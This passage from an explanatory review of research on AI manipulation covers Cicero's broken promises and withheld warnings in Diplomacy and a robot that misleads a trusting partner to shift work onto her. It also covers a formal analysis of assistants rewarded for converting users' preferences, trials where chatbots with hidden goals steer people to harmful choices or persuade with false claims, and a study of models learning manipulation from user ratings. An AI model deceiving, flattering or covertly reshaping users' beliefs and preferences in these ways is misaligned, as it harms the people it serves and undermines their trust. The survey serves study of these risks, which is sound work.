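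Cicero's design gives some support to each side. Cicero wrote its messages to fit the move it planned for that turn, which favours honesty. But the intended moves for later turns came from a model that imitated people, so Cicero might have made promises about those turns without a plan to keep them. The filter in step 5 also removed messages that would have revealed an attack to its victim, because of how the victim would react. This withheld information to influence the victim, even if every message sent was true. The girlfriend story was false, but probably not planned, since Cicero's intents covered only moves in the game.

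Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often players broke their word. Their software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were genuine and the software could not detect false offers of alliance. Players thought that Cicero lied more often than people did, judging 14.4% of its messages to be lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, but they knew that an AI was playing and were poor at spotting lies.

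### Practising on simulated users

Cicero's planner depended on the rules of a board game. For open-ended conversation, developers often have a second language model play the person. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated user receives a goal, such as changing a flight, and writes the customer's messages. The agent replies and uses the company's software, and a program then checks whether the final booking is correct. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that developers now also use simulated users in reinforcement learning, so the agent learns from whatever earned reward in these conversations. The agent adapts to the simulator's reactions, whether or not it forecasts anyone's responses.

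A small error in the simulator can lead the agent to learn a bad habit. Suppose the agent can change a customer's flight at once or first ask about other requirements. It scores 10 if the change meets all of the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise, and asking subtracts 1. If simulated customers state everything at the start 95% of the time, changing the flight at once scores 9.5 on average and asking first scores 9, so the agent learns not to ask. If only 60% of real customers state everything, the agent will average 6 with them instead of the 9 it would get by asking, and its score in simulation won't show this loss.

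This kind of error is common. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, were more polite and complained less. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

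Better language models were not reliably better at simulating people, except within OpenAI's GPT series. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour did worse than most general ones. When Zhou and colleagues described the differences between simulated and real users in one simulator's instructions, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) instead bases its simulated customers on a study of real shoppers.

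A simulator may also represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. They overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

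Developers may not notice such problems if they look only at the agent's reward. *UserProxyBench* describes a simulated user who states a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. The most common simulator failure it reports hardly affects the agent's reward. The reward can also be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations with no reward to be successful.

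Because the agent chooses what to write, a simulation can show what a given message will cause, but only for the simulated person. Zhou and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether real people would react to the same message in the same way. It mostly compares averages over whole conversations, and its measure of reactions to errors counts angry words in every turn, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that stronger models were more persuasive, but language models also played the people being persuaded.

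### What a chat model encodes about its user

Even without a planner or a simulator, a chat model may internally represent the person it is talking to. Researchers look for such a representation with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something about the user from the network's internal activations, a list of numbers x. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B using several thousand synthetic conversations in which the user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status was known. A linear probe computes a score w · x for each category, such as "adolescent" or "older adult", and training adjusts the weights w.

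A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but it may be there only because it was in the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is the best prediction possible from the full input. The useful figure is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

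Suppose a probe identifies users' education correctly 80% of the time, a simple classifier that sees only the words manages 78%, and the highest achievable accuracy is 88%. The probe has closed only a fifth of the gap between the classifier and that maximum. Garg re-examined the published evidence on user attributes and found that classifiers using only the text largely matched the probes. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot establish that the model has inferred its user's attributes, though it does not rule this out.

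Interventions are better evidence that the representation matters. Researchers leave the conversation as it is, shift the activations in the direction a probe has found,

x′ = x + c · w,

and see whether the reply changes. The dashboard gives users this kind of control over the model's picture of them, and so over its replies. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied how open models, including Llama and OLMo, infer a user's demographic group from stereotyped hints, such as a liking for beer, and how this shapes their answers. Steering the activations towards the identity the user had stated made the answers less stereotyped.

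Intervening on a direction in a model's activations can show that the direction affects the reply, but not what the direction represents. If shifting it towards "child" produces simpler sentences, it might encode the user's age or only a style of writing. Even a direction that does encode age only summarises the user, like the latent strategy z in a driving model. It is not a response model, because it does not predict how the user will react to each possible message. A model can learn to write simply for children from examples of people doing so, without predicting what a child will understand.

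### Predicting choices in experiments

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to predict people directly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's earlier choices, it predicts the next choice. They report that it predicted new participants better than existing cognitive models did, and that it also worked when they changed a task's story or structure.

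Critics dispute that this makes Centaur a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and models behaviour but not cognition. Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers by different processes, so matching human answers does not show that a model thinks as people do.

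An agent that only needs accurate forecasts can ignore this objection as long as it stays close to the experiments in the data. The objection matters more when the agent tries something new, because a model that has learned only regularities may fail to predict how people will react to an unfamiliar message. A model with the right mechanism can make such predictions, as the theory-of-mind car did for drivers it had no data on.

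Centaur mainly predicts what people will do next, but its training data also provide some evidence about causes. Experimenters decide what participants see, often at random, so differences in how people respond to different versions of a task are less likely to have a hidden cause than differences in chat logs. However, participants in most of these tasks choose between a few options, while an agent in conversation has to predict how people will respond to free text.

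### Stating a belief and using it

To predict someone's behaviour, a model may need both to recognise what they believe and to apply that knowledge. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested these skills separately with short stories in which a character lacks some information. For example, Anna might take an unopened carton of milk to the till when the milk has gone sour. A model might be asked whether she knows that the milk is sour, and whether she will pay for it or complain. The leading models of the time answered the first kind of question much better than the second.

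*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) repeated the test with three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model was evidently not guessing, and may have been predicting what someone who knew the facts would do.

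Much of the gap closed without retraining. When the prompt included a reminder of the character's state of mind, the model predicted behaviour correctly 63.2% of the time. Adding worked examples raised this to 66.0%, but lowered the model's accuracy from 26.2% to 14.0% when it judged whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. On another benchmark, the difference between the two skills was under 9 percentage points for all three models. Saxena and colleagues tested no frontier models, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. They do show that a model's correct answers about a person's beliefs are not good evidence that it will use those answers.

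### Predicting what a message will cause

The model takes no part in these stories, but an agent that talks to people must also predict how its own messages will change what they believe. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate messages on eight features, then trained a classifier on those ratings to predict which messages would change someone's mind. The best predictors included the emotions a message aroused about knowledge, such as curiosity, and people's willingness to share the message. These features help predict which messages will succeed, but adding one of them to a message may not make it more persuasive.

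*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test the causal question more directly. A persuader has to convince a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target cares about only some of the proposals' effects and is missing four of the nine relevant facts. It prefers C at first, and would prefer B if it learned everything. It will choose A only if the persuader reveals two particular facts and withholds others.

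In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only when new facts gave it reason to. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Persuaders could see what the target knew and valued in one condition, but had to find out by asking in the other. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did very well when it could see this information but no better than chance when it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) had found a similar pattern with the earlier o1-preview.

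This weakness differs from Llama's in the stories. Llama often failed to use beliefs it had correctly identified, while o3 could use the target's beliefs and values when it had them but did not try to find them out. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning around another mind the way people do. A simpler explanation is that o3 could have asked the right questions but did not. Since a reminder helped Llama so much, an instruction to ask first might have helped o3. Newer models may do better.

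When people replaced the program as targets, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, both when the targets played assigned roles and when the researchers measured changes in their real opinions. The advantage was statistically significant only when o3 could see what the target knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the program, were cooperative and open to rhetoric. A language agent can therefore change people's minds without predicting well how each message will affect a particular listener, and a test of how well it understands people may underestimate how much it can influence them.

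## When does modelling influence create a reason to manipulate?

OpenAI's o3 changed people's minds in those experiments, but changing someone's mind is not always manipulation. A doctor can change a patient's mind by explaining a test result. We need to know what counts as manipulation before asking when a model of human responses gives an agent a reason to manipulate, but researchers disagree about the definition.

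### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four concepts in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

- A car noses into a gap so that the driver behind slows down.
- An app reminds a man to take his blood-pressure tablets, as he asked it to. It earns reward when he takes them, and it has learned that he responds best to messages that mention his daughter.
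- A chatbot trained on users' ratings praises a poor business plan because praise earns high ratings.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. All three systems have an incentive to influence someone, so the presence of an incentive isn't enough to distinguish manipulation from a useful reminder. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may never learn a behaviour it has an incentive for, and that it can manipulate without any incentive to do so. For example, a language model may learn to manipulate by imitating novels and web pages, so auditors have to examine its training data as well as its objective.

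On their definition, a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. A car that plans with a response model fits this definition. The chatbot is harder to classify, because it may praise plans out of a trained habit, without predicting anyone's reaction. One promising test is whether a system adapts to keep its influence, for example whether the chatbot tries something else when a user responds badly to praise. Leaving intent out of the definition also causes a problem, because a system that took a manipulative action once while trying things at random would then count as manipulative.

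Philosophers who write about manipulation between people also disagree about whether it requires intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, Susser and his co-authors say it does, while Baron requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Baron's standard may fit the chatbot's developers better than the chatbot if they keep training it on ratings they know reward flattery.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires some covertness. In their view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. The car would then be coercing the driver, because she can see what it is doing and it leaves her only one acceptable option, which is to brake. Her judgement is unimpaired, and the car relies on it to get her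 to brake.

The reminder is a less clear case. The man knows that the app is meant to get him to take his tablets, but not why it keeps mentioning his daughter. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule can settle what a person must be unaware of. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. For instance, flattery might work on a user who recognises it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is also hidden from them. The reminder is not manipulation under this definition, because the man knows its goal.

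On one definition of *harm*, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. The car delays the driver by a second or two, the reminder helps, and the chatbot could cost its user his savings. But influence that looks manipulative is not always clearly harmful. When a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, far more people are registered, partly because changing a default takes effort. Judging harm also requires deciding how the person would have changed without the system, and which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid these decisions by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. A maths tutor that chose exercises to improve a pupil's understanding would then count as manipulative.

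The table applies six definitions to the three cases. The second, third and fourth are common ways of characterising manipulation that Carroll and colleagues take from a review by the philosopher Noggle. The fifth is Susser's.

| Manipulation is | Car nudges in | Health reminder | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any intentional influence | Yes | Yes | If it has intent |
| Pressure to do something | Yes | Slightly | No |
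| Trickery | No | No | Yes |
| Influence that bypasses reason | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Intentional, covert use of someone's weaknesses | No | Perhaps | If it has intent |
| Covert steering towards a hidden objective | No | No | If users do not know what earns it reward |

If manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's judgement, the car is not manipulating the driver, the chatbot probably is manipulating its user, and the reminder is a borderline case. The car would be manipulating her if it got the same result by deception, for example by swerving as though it had lost control.

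### How misleading a trusting person becomes the best plan

Ordinary planning can lead an agent to deceive. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a case in which a person does not know a robot's objective and infers it from the robot's actions.

In their example, a robot and a person set a table in two steps. Only one of them can carry plates in each step, and can bring at most two. Both want as many plates as possible on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. Each plate on the table adds 1 to each one's reward, and bringing u plates in one step subtracts cu² from the carrier's reward. The factor c is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person, who does not know the robot's value.

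A robot that ignored its effect on her beliefs would compare u − cu² for one plate and for two. Two plates are better whenever c is below 1/3, so this robot would bring two each time. A *trusting* person assumes that the robot chooses this way. If it brings only one plate, she concludes that its c is above 1/3 and brings the next two herself.

| How the robot models the person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
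|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the robot's objective | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Will believe whatever suits the robot | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational, and fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, with the same initial belief | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The reward of the robot in the last row has no term concerning deception. The robot misleads the person because its planner treats her belief about c as part of the state, along with the number of plates on the table, and its actions change both. Bringing one plate instead of two lowers its reward by 0.4 in the first step but raises it by 0.8 in the second, because the robot gets 2 if she carries two plates and only 1.2 if it carries them itself.

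Deception increases the robot's reward here because the person acts on her belief about the robot, the robot's actions change that belief, and their rewards differ. If the robot had maximised the sum of both rewards, it would have brought all four plates, for a total of 6.4 instead of 4.8. The petition forecaster that announced 1.0 had a similar incentive, since its loss measured something other than what readers wanted from a forecast.

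The rational person in the third row is harder to fool because she knows that the robot might bring one plate to mislead her. But when she knew very little about the robot's c beforehand, seeing one plate was enough to make her take over too.

In a second simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The person at first underestimated how much the robot disliked effort. A robot that planned around a trusting person began by pulling the table away from the goal. This convinced her that it had little interest in reaching the goal, so she pushed more, and both of them did better overall. A definition of manipulation that requires harm to the person would not cover this robot, although it misled her on purpose. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, however, the robot sometimes did worse than robots with simpler models.

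Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to balance a virtual pendulum from a keyboard with a robot's help. One version of the robot always steadied the pendulum. The other unbalanced it at the start of the task to get the person more involved. With the second version, participants spent significantly more of the time controlling the pendulum, but it stayed upright for less. They felt they understood both robots about equally well, but wrongly believed that the second did not have the goal of keeping the pendulum upright. Their agreement that it had this goal averaged 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the first robot.

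People did misread the robot, but it was following a simple rule inspired by the trusting model, so the study does not show a planner discovering how to deceive real people. It also does not show that the false belief caused the extra effort, because a pendulum that is repeatedly knocked over takes more work to balance regardless of what people believe about the robot's motives.

### When the agent can change what the person wants

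The plate-carrying robot changed what a person believed about it. An agent may also change what a person wants, so that they judge the result by different preferences from those they had at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than holding her to her plan, which leaves her content with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

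An ordinary planning problem has one reward function. A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, has a whole family of them, written R_θ. Here θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's action changes the world and the person together:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The latent strategy z in earlier models also changed with the agent's actions, but it only helped predict what a person would do. In a DR-MDP, θ also determines how the person would score the agent. Adding θ to the state, as planners do with z, therefore doesn't settle what the agent should maximise. A person may score the same action differently when θ changes, so somebody has to decide which value of θ to use for scoring.

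Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook. His scores for each action are below. Those for doing nothing come from an appendix example that the paper describes as mathematically identical.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
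|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

Original Bob would not want the system to show him conspiracy theories even if he already believed them, while Converted Bob would want it to even if he had stopped believing them.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. Over five steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

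−100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = +300,

while doing nothing earns 5 × 10 = +50. The system therefore converts him. Original Bob would score the same five steps at −500. Over H steps, conversion earns 100H − 200 and doing nothing earns 10H, so conversion is the better plan from the third step onwards. Like the robot that brought one plate, the system accepts a loss at first for a larger gain later.

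Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for settings where a person can change only once. If the agent's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influencing the person is the best plan under real-time reward over a long enough horizon. Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using real-time reward, since they add up clicks and each click reflects the user's state at the time.

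Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would if the agent did nothing. This includes side effects, so an objective that only rewarded random behaviour could meet the definition if that behaviour happened to change people. The "instrumental control incentive" in the first section is narrower, because it requires the change in the person to be a means to reward. They chose the broader definition because accidental influence may also do damage.

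### Keeping people as they were

One remedy is to score everything by the preferences the person had at the start. Bob's original preferences give five steps of inaction a score of +50 and five steps of conspiracy theories −500, so the system leaves him alone.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the same objective leads the system to keep him that way. If he drifts back to his old outlook by chance, the system converts him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because once locked in, Bob may ask for more of the same. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to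 question them.

Scoring by initial preferences can even lead an assistant to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and by his initial preferences it should. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his initial preferences. An assistant maximising real-time reward would have left Derek alone because it would count his unhappiness as a poet, so each objective protects only one of the two men.

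### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which they call notions of alignment. The table's third column gives the best policy for Bob over at least three steps if he starts with his original outlook.

| Notion | What it counts | What it does to Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
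| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Converts him | Ignores what the person wanted before |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in the starting point, or makes people like Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Preferences the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Cannot aim for better preferences than those, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
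| Constrained real-time reward | Preferences at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence, and often everything except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Present preferences, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Still favours clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has chosen | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the result may still push the person away from that choice |
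| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive to influence. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns +100 as judged by the person he becomes, while leaving him alone earns +10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity with the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer that has already won them over by flattery or by hiding information is rated more highly. The analogy rests on simplifying assumptions, but it fits the chatbot that praised the business plan.

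Myopic reward fails in a different case. Clickbait gets a better short-term reaction from a user than ordinary news but leaves them disillusioned with the site. A system that considers only the next step shows clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. The myopic system also keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when they first interact.

Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both depend on how the person would have changed without the system. Natural shifts reward scores the agent's actions by the preferences the person would have had in that case. Derek would have stayed ambitious and not become a poet, so the assistant is rewarded for serving his ambition and pushes him to write. Constrained real-time reward requires that his preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, so the assistant may not turn him into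 a poet. The same rule would stop a tutor from giving a child a love of reading.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence only when it is clearly desirable. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that the person in state θ would expect from policy π. The agent may use π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could reach.

It picks a permitted policy that no other permitted policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory even once leaves original Bob 110 worse off than doing nothing, so the rule forbids it.

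Converted Bob would object just as strongly to inaction, but inaction always passes because the rule compares every policy with it. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as inaction. A news site has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person that only manipulation could produce. If the reminder app could turn the man against medicine, the version of him who distrusted medicine could block reminders he wants now.

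### Do the results depend on the numbers?

Carroll and colleagues invented Bob's scores, and they acknowledge that the conflict between his two selves depends on those scores. They chose values they thought a reward-learning method could plausibly produce by asking people, or inferring, how they would score each action in their current state. Such methods pick up biases and moods as well as settled preferences, so the researchers doubt that developers could ever avoid the problem by learning someone's "true" reward function, if one exists.

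Real-time reward creates an incentive to convert Bob because converted Bob scores conspiracy theories higher than original Bob scores inaction. A larger initial penalty only delays the point at which conversion becomes the better plan. If original Bob scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000 instead of −100, conversion would still be better from 13 steps onwards. But if converted Bob gave conspiracy theories only +5, less than the +10 that original Bob gives to inaction, real-time reward would never favour conversion.

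This comparison assumes that +100 from converted Bob is worth ten times as much as +10 from original Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons, both between people and between one person's selves at different times. A defender of real-time reward might reply that if conversion is so bad, original Bob should object more strongly as the horizon lengthens, so that converting him never increases total reward. But then converted Bob could raise his own scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

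Some of the failures do not depend on such comparisons. Initial reward keeps a converted Bob converted because he prefers it, however we scale his scores. ParetoUD compares each version of Bob only with himself, so it forbids everything but inaction as long as original Bob objects to conspiracy theories. These examples show that none of the eight objectives is reliable in every setting, but not how often a real assistant would face someone like Bob. Carroll and colleagues call for work with real human data.

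### Manipulation and encouragement with the same payoffs

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired and won't want to be nudged.

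This example comes from Carroll and colleagues, and it has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the system that converted Bob, but any rule based only on the structure must treat the two alike. A system optimizing real-time reward would nudge Diana and convert Bob, while one using ParetoUD would do neither. A designer could choose a different objective for each case, but a general assistant would meet many such cases that nobody had anticipated.

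One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and that a complete description would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on this incompleteness, but reply that in practice it would be very hard to include everything relevant or to get people to express it as rewards. That is a fair point about current methods, but it leaves open whether some formal model could separate manipulation from education. A DR-MDP records that Bob changed and how he scores the result, but it omits facts that definitions of manipulation depend on: whether the system argued with him or tricked him, whether he knew what it was doing, and whether he had agreed to it.

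Carroll and colleagues suggest a helpful extension that would let people score changes in their own preferences. Diana might say in advance that she wants to learn to enjoy exercise, and Bob might say that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist. This could let the trainer act on Diana's wish without also permitting the other system to convert Bob. But an agent may be able to influence these higher-order preferences too, so designers would still have to decide when a person's approval of a change counts.

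An agent can change its users' preferences without modelling the change, so leaving preference change out of the model would not avoid the problem. Carroll and colleagues therefore want developers to model these changes openly, although they doubt that any single objective is the right one. They take some comfort in the fact that people often manage to help others whose preferences change, even without a theory of how best to do it.

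## What evidence is there that AI systems manipulate people?

Bob and the system that had a reason to manipulate him were invented. Research on real systems addresses three separate questions. Trials with volunteers measure how well a system can change people's minds. Training experiments test whether a system learns to exploit people when this earns it reward. Records of conversations and incidents show how systems treat people when nobody has told them to persuade or deceive. An answer to one question doesn't settle the others, because a system may be very persuasive without ever misleading anybody, or habitually flatter its users without changing many minds.

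### How well can language models change minds?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI and did not say which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

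Compared with the neutral chat, the AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

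The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But nobody varied the number of claims by itself, so other features of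 long, fast messages may matter too.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the neutral chat. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

These results show persuasion but not necessarily manipulation, because the models in the opinion experiments were told to persuade by giving information. However, some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders, and participants rarely noticed. Whether participants felt lied to had almost no correlation with the share of false claims in the conversation, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

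In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that where additional training and different instructions made language models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different instructions by up to 27%. A company that rewards a model only for changing minds may therefore unintentionally train it to make more false claims.

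A rapid stream of claims might also bypass people's judgement by leaving them no time to think. Opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, so if this explained the AI's effect, that effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' did. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because both remaining effects were small and uncertain.

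All the participants had agreed to paid online conversations, and their persuaders were strangers. People who would avoid such a conversation may react differently, and a friend or doctor may be more persuasive than any of the humans in the table.

### What happens when a model has orders to manipulate?

Some trials study manipulation directly by giving a chatbot a goal that it hides from the person. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to consider imaginary situations about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three chatbots, and rated them again. One chatbot tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a set of psychological tactics, such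 as inducing guilt.

In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful chatbot and in about 42% with either manipulative chatbot. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative chatbots. The paper reports two figures for the helpful chatbot, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section, but the gap is large either way.

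The tactics did not increase the rate of harmful switches, though they may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial situations, 29% of participants who talked to the chatbot with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the one without. Most participants still called both chatbots helpful.

The choices were imaginary, so participants did not risk losing money or a friend. Sabour and colleagues also screened out people at risk of distress, who may be easier to manipulate. Because the helpful chatbot wasn't promoting a harmful option, the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from manipulation rather than from one-sided advice of any kind.

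*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a design that can address this last problem. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India considered questions about public policy, finance or health. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Others talked to the same model with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them or make up information. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. Participants then reported their views and decided whether to act on them, including by committing money.

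Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the company's model could manipulate when told to, and that it could change participants' beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between topics and between countries, so findings from British voters may not apply much to Indian patients.

The researchers also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A model might use guilt in every conversation without changing anyone's mind, or persuade someone to empty a savings account with a single false deadline. Auditors therefore need to measure both attempts and effects. Even then, a changed mind does not prove that manipulation worked, because the same conversation may contain sound arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

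### Can training teach a model to exploit people?

In both of these studies, the researchers gave the model its hidden goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead tested whether a model would learn to manipulate people merely because this earned it good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and repeated this cycle:

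1. the model talks to simulated users;
2. another language model rates each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would;
3. the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become good examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth become bad ones;
4. training makes the model more likely to write replies like the good examples and less likely to write replies like the bad ones.

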